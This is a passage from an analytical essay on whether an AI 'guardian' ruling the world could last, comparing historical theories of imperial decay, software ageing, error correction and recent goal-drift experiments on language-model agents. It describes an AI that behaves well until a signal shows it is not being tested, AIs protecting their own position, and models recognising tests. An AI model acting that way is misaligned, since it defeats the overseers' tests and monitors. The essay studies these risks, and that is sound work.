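The singleton would find it harder to monitor an AI more capable than itself, because it might not understand what that AI was doing. It would have to stay ahead of every other AI or ban any that could overtake it. Staying ahead could conflict with keeping its values stable. If the builders froze its design to prevent its goals from changing, it would depend entirely on the ban, and one failure of enforcement could allow a superior rival to emerge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage if one system ran everything.

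Settlements in space could also become rivals. People who left without permission could build a civilisation out of the singleton's reach until it was strong enough to be a threat. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Leaving might therefore take little of an advanced civilisation's energy, and the singleton would have to prevent every unauthorised departure or settle the available places first.

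Authorised settlements might also break away. Empires have repeatedly given way to nation-states, often after wars of independence, as people came to believe that a government should represent their own nation. A guardian on Earth would struggle to prevent this around another star, since a message would take years to arrive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each settlement could have its own AI with exactly the same values, which would keep the settlement loyal without orders from Earth. That works only if every copy keeps those values, even where the others cannot easily check it.

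If a settlement did break away, the effect on people elsewhere would depend on whether star systems were easier to attack or to defend. If defence was easier, the guardian could keep protecting the people in its own system but could not retake the one it had lost. If attack was easier, a weapon built in one system could threaten all of them, and the guardian would again be one power among several.

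Alien civilisations are the one rival that control of Earth could not prevent, and they might be stronger than the singleton at first contact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider them the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable order over billions or trillions of years. In the best models they know of, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, so aliens probably make little difference to whether a guardian lasts for the next few million years.

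## Which causes of decay depend on mortal, self-interested people?

A guardian with no rivals could still fail from within, as most Chinese dynasties did. Many theories of internal decay depend on human leaders dying or on an institution's staff having aims of their own. An AI might have neither problem. But people would still live under its protection, and some of the theories would apply to them even if the AI never changed.

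### Fading solidarity and lost founders

The oldest of these theories comes from the North African historian Ibn Khaldun, who wrote the *Muqaddimah*, an introduction to world history, in 1377. In a passage published in English as *Empires have Their Natural Term*, he wrote that an empire "seldom outlives three generations". The founders are nomads used to hardship who fight for one another. Their children settle and grow comfortable. The grandchildren know nothing of the old life and have to hire others to defend them. By then they have lost what Ibn Khaldun called *asabiyya*, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics translates as "solidarity" or "group feeling".

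Ibn Khaldun counted a generation as forty years, so his limit of three generations is 120 years. The records don't fit that limit well. Of Arbesman's 41 ancient empires, 18 lasted at least 200 years, and the eleven Chinese dynasties described earlier averaged about 160. Ibn Khaldun was mainly describing dynasties founded by desert tribes, so his timing may be right only for them.

His theory assumes that people cannot inherit their parents' experience. An AI could, since a copy that started work in the guardian's third century might have complete memories of the first. But new generations would still replace the people under its protection. After a century or so, nobody alive would remember the danger that led people to build it, and many might notice only its restrictions. That would matter if the guardian depended on their consent.

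The German sociologist Max Weber argued that people sometimes obey a leader because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts, which he called charisma. This kind of authority cannot outlast the leader unless followers turn it into something more ordinary, such as a hereditary title or an office with rules. If Weber was right, a regime that depends on one person should be especially fragile when that person dies.

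There is some evidence that a ruler's death is one such cause. *When Dictators Die*, by the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), examines what happens to a regime after its ruler dies. Their summary for the politics site Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed in 22% of cases, compared with 6% for those that had a strong party or a similar institution.

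Even the personalised regimes usually survived. Across all 79 deaths, the same group was in power under the same rules a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. This comparison makes death look safer than it is, because the organisers of a revolt are often trying to end the regime, and because the rulers who died in office had already lasted 16 years on average. Still, the regime had ended within five years of the death in only 24% of cases. If autocracies last ten years on average, as Cherif and Barley found using a different definition of a regime, 39% would end in any five years.

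An AI that kept running would not lose its authority by dying, so Weber's theory would apply to a guardian only if people obeyed it out of devotion to its human founders or trusted only one particular version of it.

### Succession in the Soviet Union and China

In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan thinks that succession was the great weakness of twentieth-century totalitarianism. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but neither managed to pass on his policies. After Stalin's death in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev freed most of the slave labourers, killed far fewer people and let many of Stalin's victims back into the Party. The leaders who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the Party's past but did not bring back mass murder. By the 1980s the Party struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to promote, and in 1985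 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and began moving towards a market economy.

Caplan argues that these regimes changed because their new leaders were less willing to sacrifice lives, not because their policies had failed. He says Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In a later blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he suggests that later leaders were less ruthless because revolutions bring ruthless true believers to the top, whereas a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations.

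The historian Joseph Torigian argues that these successions were more a settling of scores than a contest between visions of the future, contrary to the common view that reformers defeated conservatives. If he is right, Caplan's suggestion that the Soviet leadership could have saved itself by considering only hard-liners would have been hard to follow, because beliefs did not decide who won. But policy changed a great deal after both deaths, so succession threatened the regime's purpose whichever view is correct.

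This is compatible with the high survival rates that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found, because they asked whether the same group stayed in power, and the Communist parties of both countries did. Mortality may have little effect on whether an institution keeps its power and a much larger effect on how it uses that power.

An AI would not have to hand power to a successor who had grown up in a different world. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests that a regime could avoid the succession problem by encoding its aims in an AI system that persists.

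### What if dictators did not age?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that authoritarian rulers who did not age would stay in power for an average of only four more years, on top of about 12. If death were what limits a ruler's power, the difference should be much larger. His statistical model used databases of political leaders to estimate how much a ruler's age raises the risk of losing power. He described it in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

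Sandberg roughly estimated, using what he called "a little statistical model", that dictators would rule for 16 years instead of 12 if they did not age. That would mean ageing accounts for only a quarter of the danger to their rule, if the risks are constant and independent. Sandberg said most dictators fall to the powerful people they surround themselves with. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite his estimate in Forethought's report on lock-in as a reason to doubt that succession matters as much as Caplan thinks.

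Caplan gave an immortal Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year over the 65 years since Stalin's death, which is lower than the yearly risk to an average ancient empire. At Sandberg's average of 16 years, the yearly risk would be about 6%, and Stalin's chance of still ruling in 2018 would be about 2%.

Stalin had already ruled for decades, whereas Sandberg's average includes many rulers who fell in their first few years, when the risk is high. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at authoritarian leaders since the Cold War who had held power for at least 20 years. The most common exit was death in office (31%), followed by revolts (24%), while coups removed only 10%. Among those who were at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. If the other risks stayed the same,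 ending ageing would roughly double these rulers' expected remaining time in power.

That last group must be small, since the whole dataset contains only 181 leaders. But it is probably a better comparison for a guardian than the average dictator is, because an AI in sole charge of the world would be unusually secure. Longer lives may already be having some effect. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to medical advances and dictators' better strategies for keeping power.

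### Soldiers and officials

If most rulers are brought down by the people around them, replacing those people with machines should extend a guardian's lifespan more than ending ageing would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide rebellions into those that a regime's own supporters launch or allow, and those that succeed even though the supporters resist. An AI that did the work of the soldiers and officials would prevent the first kind as long as it remained loyal. The second kind would be very unlikely to succeed against a guardian with far more military power than everyone else.

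This is a strong argument, because disloyal soldiers also matter in popular uprisings. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that when crowds force out a long-serving ruler, the security forces have usually refused to protect him or stepped in to remove him. Many of the rebels and generals who brought down Chinese dynasties needed armed men to change sides.

Human soldiers sometimes protect the public by refusing orders to attack it, but an army of obedient machines would follow whoever controlled it. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that advanced AI could help small groups seize power because they would no longer need many people to cooperate. According to 80,000 Hours, he suggests that perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones would be enough. A guardian with such an army would be safer from mutiny, but people would be in more danger if someone altered the guardian's goals.

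Officials can also ruin an institution without rebelling. The sociologist Robert Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy even though a small group of officials largely controlled it. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that the same thing happens in every large organisation, and called this the "iron law of oligarchy". Thousands of members cannot run a party together, so they appoint full-time leaders. The leaders acquire skills and information that the members lack, control the party's newspapers and funds, and become attached to their positions. Eventually they care more about preserving the organisation than about its original aims.

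*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception to the iron law of oligarchy, an American printers' union in which two parties had regularly replaced each other in office. But the book treats the union as an unusual case that needed explaining.

An AI would not need a salary and might not want status. The rest of Michels's argument would apply to it more strongly than to any party official, because people would understand so little of what it did. It would also have a good reason to protect its own position, since it could not protect anyone else after losing power. It might believe that each new precaution was necessary and still devote most of its effort to protecting itself.

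In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who has different aims and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Such problems closed about a quarter of the Benedictine abbeys that Rost and colleagues studied. An AI that was neither greedy nor mortal would cause the same problem if its builders had given it slightly wrong goals and nobody could tell. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans. They think this could change with enough effort, because developers can test an AI in many simulated situations and may learn to read its thoughts.

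### Interest groups and frustrated elites

The economist Mancur Olson thought that stability causes decline. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that a small group with a lot to gain can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little to lose. Such groups form slowly but rarely disband, so a country that avoids invasion and revolution accumulates more and more of them. They obtain tariffs, subsidies and restrictions on competition that benefit their members and hold back everyone else.

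If a group's members earn 1% of a country's income, they bear only about 1% of any loss to the whole economy. They therefore gain from a law that brings them $1 million unless it costs the country more than $100 million.

Olson's best-known evidence was that West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain after the Second World War. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of their interest groups, while Britain had kept its own. But countries often grow quickly when they are rebuilding, so the difference in interest groups may explain only part of the difference in growth. Olson was also explaining slow growth, which is much less severe than the end of a state.

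His theory would apply to a guardian almost unchanged, because it is about the people who ask for favours. A successful guardian would give them centuries of stability to organise. Bribes and votes would not sway it, but it would need to know how its rules burdened people, and the best-organised groups would supply much of that information. Suppose it banned dangerous research on viruses. A drug company might make a good case for exempting one valuable project, and other companies would then do the same. After several hundred reasonable exemptions, the ban might no longer protect anyone. A guardian that enforced only a few simple rules would have fewer favours to give.

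Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work and puts more weight on competition within the elite. In good times, more people acquire the wealth or education to compete for high positions, but the number of positions hardly grows. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction". Some of those who miss out turn against the regime, and they find followers if ordinary people are getting poorer. Bennett's simulation, in which a growing warrior elite eventually splits the state, uses a simple version of this idea.

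Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov described the pattern in eight long cycles of growth and crisis in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Turchin has also suggested that Ibn Khaldun's cycles were shorter than Europe's because powerful men in the societies he described could have several wives, so the elite grew faster. In 2010 Turchin forecast that political instability in the United States would rise in the years around 2020, and it did. This is some evidence for his theory, but one successful forecast cannot show that elite overproduction caused the instability.

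An AI's copies would multiply only if someone chose to run more of them, and they need not want promotion. But a guardian could worsen the competition among people for powerful positions by permanently taking the top ones. Frustrated politicians and generals could do little against an AI with its own police, but they might campaign to have it shut down if it relied on several governments to keep it running.

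### Upgrades and factions

Even an ageless AI might need a successor. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that most autocrats avoid naming one because the chosen person could build support and take over early. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan took the risk in 2019, when he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies.

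A guardian would take a similar risk whenever it upgraded itself. If the new version was more capable, the old one might not be able to check the new one's goals properly, and could not take back control if something went wrong. Suppose the guardian upgraded every ten years, with a 1% chance each time that its purpose would change. Its chance of keeping the same purpose through 1,000 years, or 100 upgrades, would be about 37%. For an even chance over a million years, the risk per upgrade would have to be about 7 in a million.

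An AI guardian could refuse all upgrades. Caplan points out that a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that would weaken the regime. But a guardian that stopped improving might be unable to deal with new dangers.

The guardian could also consult an untouched copy of the original AI, as in MacAskill's example of a fixed constitution. But that copy would lack information about events since its creation, and whoever briefed it could influence its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose briefing several copies in different ways and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others.

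The copies might still disagree about what their mandate meant. If an AI's values are a mixture of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, then different experiences could make the copies' values diverge. A copy that had spent a century preventing wars might interpret "protect humanity" differently from one that had spent it preventing epidemics. The copies could form factions without being selfish, just as religious movements have often split because sincere believers disagreed about a text they all accepted.

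Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a majority vote could remove random errors. If each of five copies of an AI has a 10% chance of misreading the mandate in a particular case, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same mistake because they had the same training, the risk is still 10%. Where copies could not resolve a disagreement, a cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its AIs away from similar questions. In the extreme case, it could prevent any reasoning that might change their values. That would reduce the risk of a split but make a mistake in the original mandate much harder to correct.

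| Theory | What it assumes | Does it carry over to an AI guardian? |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity fades (Ibn Khaldun) | New generations lack the founders' experience | In part: the AI could keep its memories, but the public would change |
| A founder's charisma is lost (Weber) | People obey because of one leader's gifts | No, unless people trust only the founders or one version of the AI |
| Successors change course (Caplan) | Leaders die and their replacements have other beliefs | In part: upgrades could change its purpose |
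| Soldiers and officials rebel | The regime needs human supporters | No, if loyal machines do their work |
| Leaders put the organisation first (Michels) | Leaders want to keep their positions and members cannot supervise them | In part: it might protect its position in order to do its job |
| Agents pursue their own aims (principal-agent theory) | The agent's aims differ and nobody can fully observe its work | Yes, unless its builders get its goals right |
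| Interest groups accumulate (Olson) | Society is stable and an authority can grant favours | Yes |
| Too many people compete for elite positions (Turchin) | Ambitious people outnumber the positions | In part: among people, but not necessarily among AIs |

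## Which causes of decay could affect an AI as well?

An AI could decay even if it never died and had no greed or ambition. Its work could become too expensive, its rules too complicated to change, or its instructions out of date. A single flaw could also affect every copy of it.

### Falling returns on complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006) argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* that societies can ruin themselves by solving problems. When a government faces a raid or a famine, it usually adds officials, rules or specialists. This often works, so the government does it again. But it tries the cheapest solutions first, so later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually extra spending achieves almost nothing, and the society has little in reserve for the next shock.

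His main example is Rome, which Tainter, Allen and colleagues (2003) describe in *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain*. Conquest paid for itself at first, and by 167 BC the Romans could stop levying taxes at home. Once the plunder ran out, they had to pay for defending and administering the provinces out of yearly harvests, which barely covered ordinary costs. In AD 64 the emperor Nero, who needed money for a war and for rebuilding the capital after a fire, cut the silver in Rome's main coin from 98% to 93%. Two centuries later the coin was less than 2% silver.

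After fifty years of almost constant war, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine saved the Roman Empire by doubling the army and building a much larger administration, with a tax register that listed individual households and fields. Taxes apparently doubled between 324 and 364. Many farmers who couldn't pay fled, and in some provinces between a third and a half of the arable land lay deserted. In 476, soldiers whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

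Complexity alone cannot explain why the Western Roman Empire fell, because the eastern half had the same costly administration and lasted almost a thousand years longer. In the seventh century, after plague and invasion had destroyed much of its revenue, the Byzantine government simplified itself, which Tainter calls "truly rare". It halved army pay in 616 and again around 659, then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. The empire later recovered and nearly doubled in size after 840.

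Falling returns could affect a guardian too, because anyone sensible solves the easiest problems first, which leaves the harder ones. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) even restates Tainter's idea in physical terms, modelling a society as a chain of energy stocks that run down. Suppose one unit of surveillance catches 90% of dangerous laboratories, and each further unit catches 90% of those that remain. The third unit would cost as much as the first and catch a hundredth as many. As dangerous technology became cheaper, the guardian would need more and more units to keep people as safe as before.

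A guardian might be able to sustain growing complexity for a very long time. Tainter thinks modern Europe escaped falling returns partly by luck, because it found new lands and then fossil fuels to support its growing complexity. An AI that could collect much more of the Sun's energy would have a lot of room to grow. But if it froze technology to keep its own goals stable, it might not be able to expand this way.

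### Rot without a replacement

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries more about rigidity than cost. When programmers adapt software to new features or hardware, they tend to connect parts that used to be separate. Changing one part then requires changing others, so the software becomes harder to change and changes less. Programmers can tidy it up for a while, but they almost always end up replacing large systems with new ones written from scratch.

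Hanson sees the same pattern in empires and in legal codes, which the emperor Justinian had to simplify in the sixth century. Firms fit the pattern less well, because older firms grow more slowly but, as Daepp and colleagues found, are no more likely to die. Hanson contrasts all of these with competitive industries and the living world as a whole, which keep improving even though their individual firms and organisms decay. He asks which group a world government would belong to, but doesn't claim to know.

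The difference seems to be that something new can replace the parts that decay. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) reproduces an early version of a law of software, from 1974, under which a system changes until it is "more economical to replace it". An office that is unhappy with its software can buy another product, but people living under a guardian that allowed no competitor could not replace it.

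The guardian could build its own successor, but it might pass on its blind spots, and it would decide when it needed replacing. Its founders could instead require people to commission a new guardian from scratch every fifty years. For that to work, somebody outside the guardian would have to keep the skills and machines needed to build a superintelligent AI, which many guardians would exist to prevent.

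A third possibility is to build the guardian from small parts that can be replaced separately. Hanson asks whether keeping a system simple and modular would be enough, and there is some evidence from old software that it might help. *Why Does Software Rot?* proposes that systems become more fragile as they adapt to particular circumstances, but it also reports counterexamples from the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. He points to Linux and the web server Apache, which still run much of the internet after many years of patching. They are good evidence that old software doesn't have to become useless. But both are open source, so anyone unhappy with them can copy the code and start a rival version, while a guardian would be patched without having any rivals.

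### Why software ages

Programs are mathematical and don't wear out, but they still grow old. David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, gives two reasons in *Software Aging* (1994). One is that owners fail to update their programs. The first product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The other is that people who don't understand a program's original design add exceptions to it, and after enough of these nobody understands the program.

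Parnas reports that in some early systems, each correction introduced more than one new error on average. If each correction introduces an average of m new errors, and m is less than one, removing one error and all the errors that result from fixing it takes an average of 1/(1 − m) corrections, which is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is one or more, the expected number is infinite, and repairs can make the program worse. A system could therefore seem manageable for years while it approached the point where nobody could repair it.

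Much software decay is due to human failings, such as impatience, missed reviews and poor documentation. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that such shortcuts create later, and Hanson relies on studies of it when he writes that software consistently decays. An AI that remembered every design decision and had time to check its work might avoid most of this debt. But Parnas thinks software ageing is inevitable even with every precaution, because designers can make a program easy to change only in ways they expect.

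Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew, argues in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) that any program used in the real world contains assumptions about it, many of them unwritten. The world keeps changing, partly because of the program itself, so more and more of these assumptions become false. The program may work well for years and then suddenly do something nobody expected. Suppose a guardian's design depends on 100 assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of becoming false. If nobody corrected them, about 10 would be false after a century and about 63 after a thousand years.

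"Laws" is a strong word for Lehman's findings. Critics objected that they might describe only IBM, and Lehman concedes that he had data on about five systems, with at most about twenty data points for each. Later tests have supported the law of continuing change more than the law of rising complexity. The argument about assumptions depends less on these data, since it requires only that the program is finite and the world changes.

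### A mandate that goes out of date

A guardian's mandate would also contain assumptions that could go out of date. "Protect humanity from catastrophe" would become less clear if some people had copied their minds into computers or altered their descendants' genes. A list of banned weapons would go out of date even sooner. Human constitutions have lasted longer when people could amend them, but an AI that can reinterpret its mandate might do so badly.

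Forethought's report on lock-in suggests storing the mandate as a mind instead of a text. The people who wrote the Bible left too few details of their views for anyone to work out what they would think about a new technology. People could ask a stored AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the guardian's founders. But the AI would have to learn how the world had changed before judging it, and what it learned might change its values.

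Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose three signs that this has happened. The first is that the AI's new view plainly contradicts its original values. The second is that an earlier version of the AI, given a fair summary of the new view, would be sure that the view broke a rule the AI had never wanted broken. The third is that the AI's conclusion depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

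These tests are useful, but the second could reject improvements as well as mistakes. A judge from 1700 who heard a fair summary of modern law would think that modern judges were badly wrong on several subjects, including some where they are right. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their methods would prevent changes that come from careful reflection as well as from error.

### What error correction can do

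The best case for a very long-lived guardian starts with hardware. A computer can protect a calculation by splitting it into steps, running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this method in the 1950s. Suppose a calculation has w steps and each step runs on k machines. If the machines are fairly reliable and fail independently, the chance that most of them get a step wrong falls exponentially as k rises. The chance of an error anywhere in the calculation is then at most about

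w × exp(−ck),

where c depends on how reliable each machine is. To stop this chance from rising as w grows, k has to grow only in proportion to log w. The total number of operations is w times k, so it grows about as w log w.

A million years of work contains 10,000 times as many steps as a century of work at the same speed. If each extra pair of machines cut the error rate tenfold, the guardian would need only eight more machines per step to be as safe from error over a million years as over a century.

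Fires and earthquakes damage many machines at once, so the guardian would also need to store its data and software in different places. Suppose it had five sites, each with a 1% chance per year of being destroyed, and replaced any lost site by the end of the year. If these losses were independent, it would lose all five in the same year about once in 10 billion years. Its chance of losing everything over a million years would be about 1 in 10,000.

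But suppose there was also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that destroyed every site, such as a deliberate attack. The guardian's chance of lasting a million years would drop to about 1 in 22,000, and adding more sites of the same kind would not raise it. The methods for protecting calculations have the same weakness because they also depend on errors being mostly independent.

Error correction also can't fix a bad goal, because it only makes sure that the machines run the program correctly. If the guardian learned something that led it to reinterpret its mandate, the machines would have made no error, and the backups would preserve the new interpretation.

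### Copies that share a flaw

A majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share, and current language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models had more similar errors, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem.

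*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

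If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Error correlation | Value of 3 forecasters | Value of 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 100 |
| 0.2 (typical people) | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 1 | 1 |

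Three models from rival companies are therefore little better than one, and a hundred would hardly be better. Copies of a single AI would presumably be even closer to the bottom row. The guardian could instead decide by a vote among AIs with different designs and training, but their values might then differ too. Identical copies are less likely to split into factions but more likely to make the same mistakes.

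### Restarting the original

Besides consulting a saved copy of the original AI, a guardian could arrange its AIs in a hierarchy of supervision, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. AIs that had learned a lot about a task would do the work, while copies that had learned less would approve the results. The supervisors would only need to recognise and block catastrophic decisions, not understand every decision. For routine work, the guardian could regularly reset its AIs to a state it had already tested.

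Comparing an AI with a saved original cannot reveal a flaw that both share. Testing can also miss flaws, because testers cannot fake some situations. For example, nobody knows how to find the factors of certain enormous numbers in a reasonable time. An AI with bad intentions could behave well until somebody showed it those factors, which would signal that it was no longer being tested. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it encounters something this new, and examining its internal computations for signs of such a plan.

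| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Random hardware faults | Mistaken goals, carried out correctly |
| Storage in many places | Local accidents and disasters | Worldwide disasters and coordinated attacks |
| Majority votes | Independent errors of judgment | Errors that most of the voters share |
| Restarting the original | Drift since the copy was saved | Flaws in the original, and misleading briefings |

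Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments that an institution could preserve information and resist outside disruption "solid", but they call their argument that AIs could be given the right goals and keep them "somewhat less certain". They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift from within if it wanted to.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. That may work for an institution whose only aim is to preserve itself. But a guardian could safely stop learning only if it could also prevent new dangers.

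### Do today's AI agents keep their goals?

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift, the tendency of an AI agent to move away from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model at the start either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. They ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's investments with those it made without pressure.

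All four models drifted. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models more forcefully to pursue only that goal removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the models were instructed to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 rounds of trading. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier trading. But it sometimes failed to sell all the polluting stocks it already held. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, which could matter for a guardian that had to end an emergency measure.

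Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the earlier trading with equally long filler text, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, the models drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that models drift partly by imitating the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

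Newer models did much better on the first test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the newer models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then gave the models the records of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and told them to take over. Several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to its assigned goal within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the inherited stocks that conflicted with it.

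A guardian's upgrades might create a similar problem, since each new version would inherit its predecessor's records and unfinished projects. Restarting an AI without those records would probably remove this kind of drift, but also much of what the AI needed to know. The results also varied with the task. In a simulated hospital, most models recovered well after taking over from the drifting agent. But they had been assigned to put insured patients first and were pressured to treat the sickest first, so most people would not want a hospital run by the models that kept their goal best.

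*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that researchers lack an agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence may be doing its job, but one that has misunderstood its orders may look just as purposeful. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) adds that a single drift score can cover at least two failures: the goal is missing from the material the agent is working with, or the goal is there but the agent loses track of what it refers to. Reminding the agent of its goal should help more when the goal is missing.

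These results are weak evidence about a superintelligent guardian. The agents made simple choices between two goals in simulations that lasted dozens of rounds. Their goals came from written instructions, whereas a guardian's would probably come largely from training, and Arike and colleagues did not study goals of that kind. The improvement between the two sets of models is encouraging, but an agent that holds firmly to its goal will do so even if the goal is mistaken. Menon and colleagues warn that such agents may be harder to correct.

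Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about very long periods. If 240 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 1.2% per run. A guardian that faced one comparable test a year could still have more than twice the yearly hazard of an ancient empire. Showing that a guardian had at least an even chance of lasting a million years would take more than four million runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to be realistic enough that the AI could not distinguish them from the real situation. In a few of Menon and colleagues' transcripts, the models already identified the situation as a possible test.

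## What do the Dutch water boards show about institutions built to protect?

Dutch water boards have guarded people against floods since the Middle Ages. The oldest, Rijnland, has existed for more than 770 years, which makes the boards one of the closest human precedents for an AI guardian. But their dykes have failed many times, sometimes disastrously, while the boards carried on. So a protective institution's long life may be weak evidence of how well it protected anyone.

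### How a water board works

A water board is a public body that looks after the dykes, drainage and water quality of one area. More than half of the Netherlands would be under water without its dunes and barriers, according to WDODelta, one of the boards. Each board levies its own taxes and holds its own elections. The boards' taxes brought in about €2.6 billion in 2014, three-quarters of it from ordinary inhabitants (Mostert, *Between arguments, interests and expertise*, 2016). In March 2023 about 14 million people could vote in the elections for 21 boards (DutchNews.nl, *Water board results due later on Thursday due to high turnout*, 2023).

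Before there were boards, each farmer beside a dyke maintained his own stretch of it. From the twelfth century, boards began to supervise this work. *Sustainability of Dutch Water Boards* (Dolfing and Snellen, 1999) describes three inspections a year. In spring the inspectors listed the repairs each farmer owed, in summer they warned anyone who had not started, and in late October they checked the work before the winter storms. If a farmer had still done nothing, the inspectors could stay at the nearest inn and eat and drink at his expense until he finished the repairs. Fines were small at first and doubled or tripled for repeated offences.

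Rijnland's first surviving privilege dates from 11 October 1255. In it, Count William II of Holland promised not to interfere with Rijnland's waterworks unless the members of its board agreed (Oud Leiden's *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland*). Flevolands Geheugen's *The Water Authorities of the Netherlands* points out that the board must therefore have existed already. Thirty years later, Count Floris V confirmed that the members would name their own successors, subject to his approval (Oud Leiden).

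The historian Milja van Tielhof argues in *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving* (2023) that the boards practised self-government, which is not the same as democracy, and that large landowners often controlled them. This contradicts the boards' defenders, who often call them the oldest democratic institutions in the country.

### Why have they lasted?

The Rijnland water board outlived the counts of Holland, Habsburg rule, the Dutch Republic, annexation by France and occupation by Germany. No conqueror seems to have had much reason to abolish it. Whoever ruled Holland needed dry land, and the boards kept it dry at the landowners' expense. They also had only one task and no army, so they were no threat to rulers.

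New rulers took away some of the boards' independence. Under French rule, the officers of one dyke board called out an emergency crew and then found they could not send it home without orders from the national Inspector of the Rivers. In the nineteenth century the boards lost their power to judge offenders.

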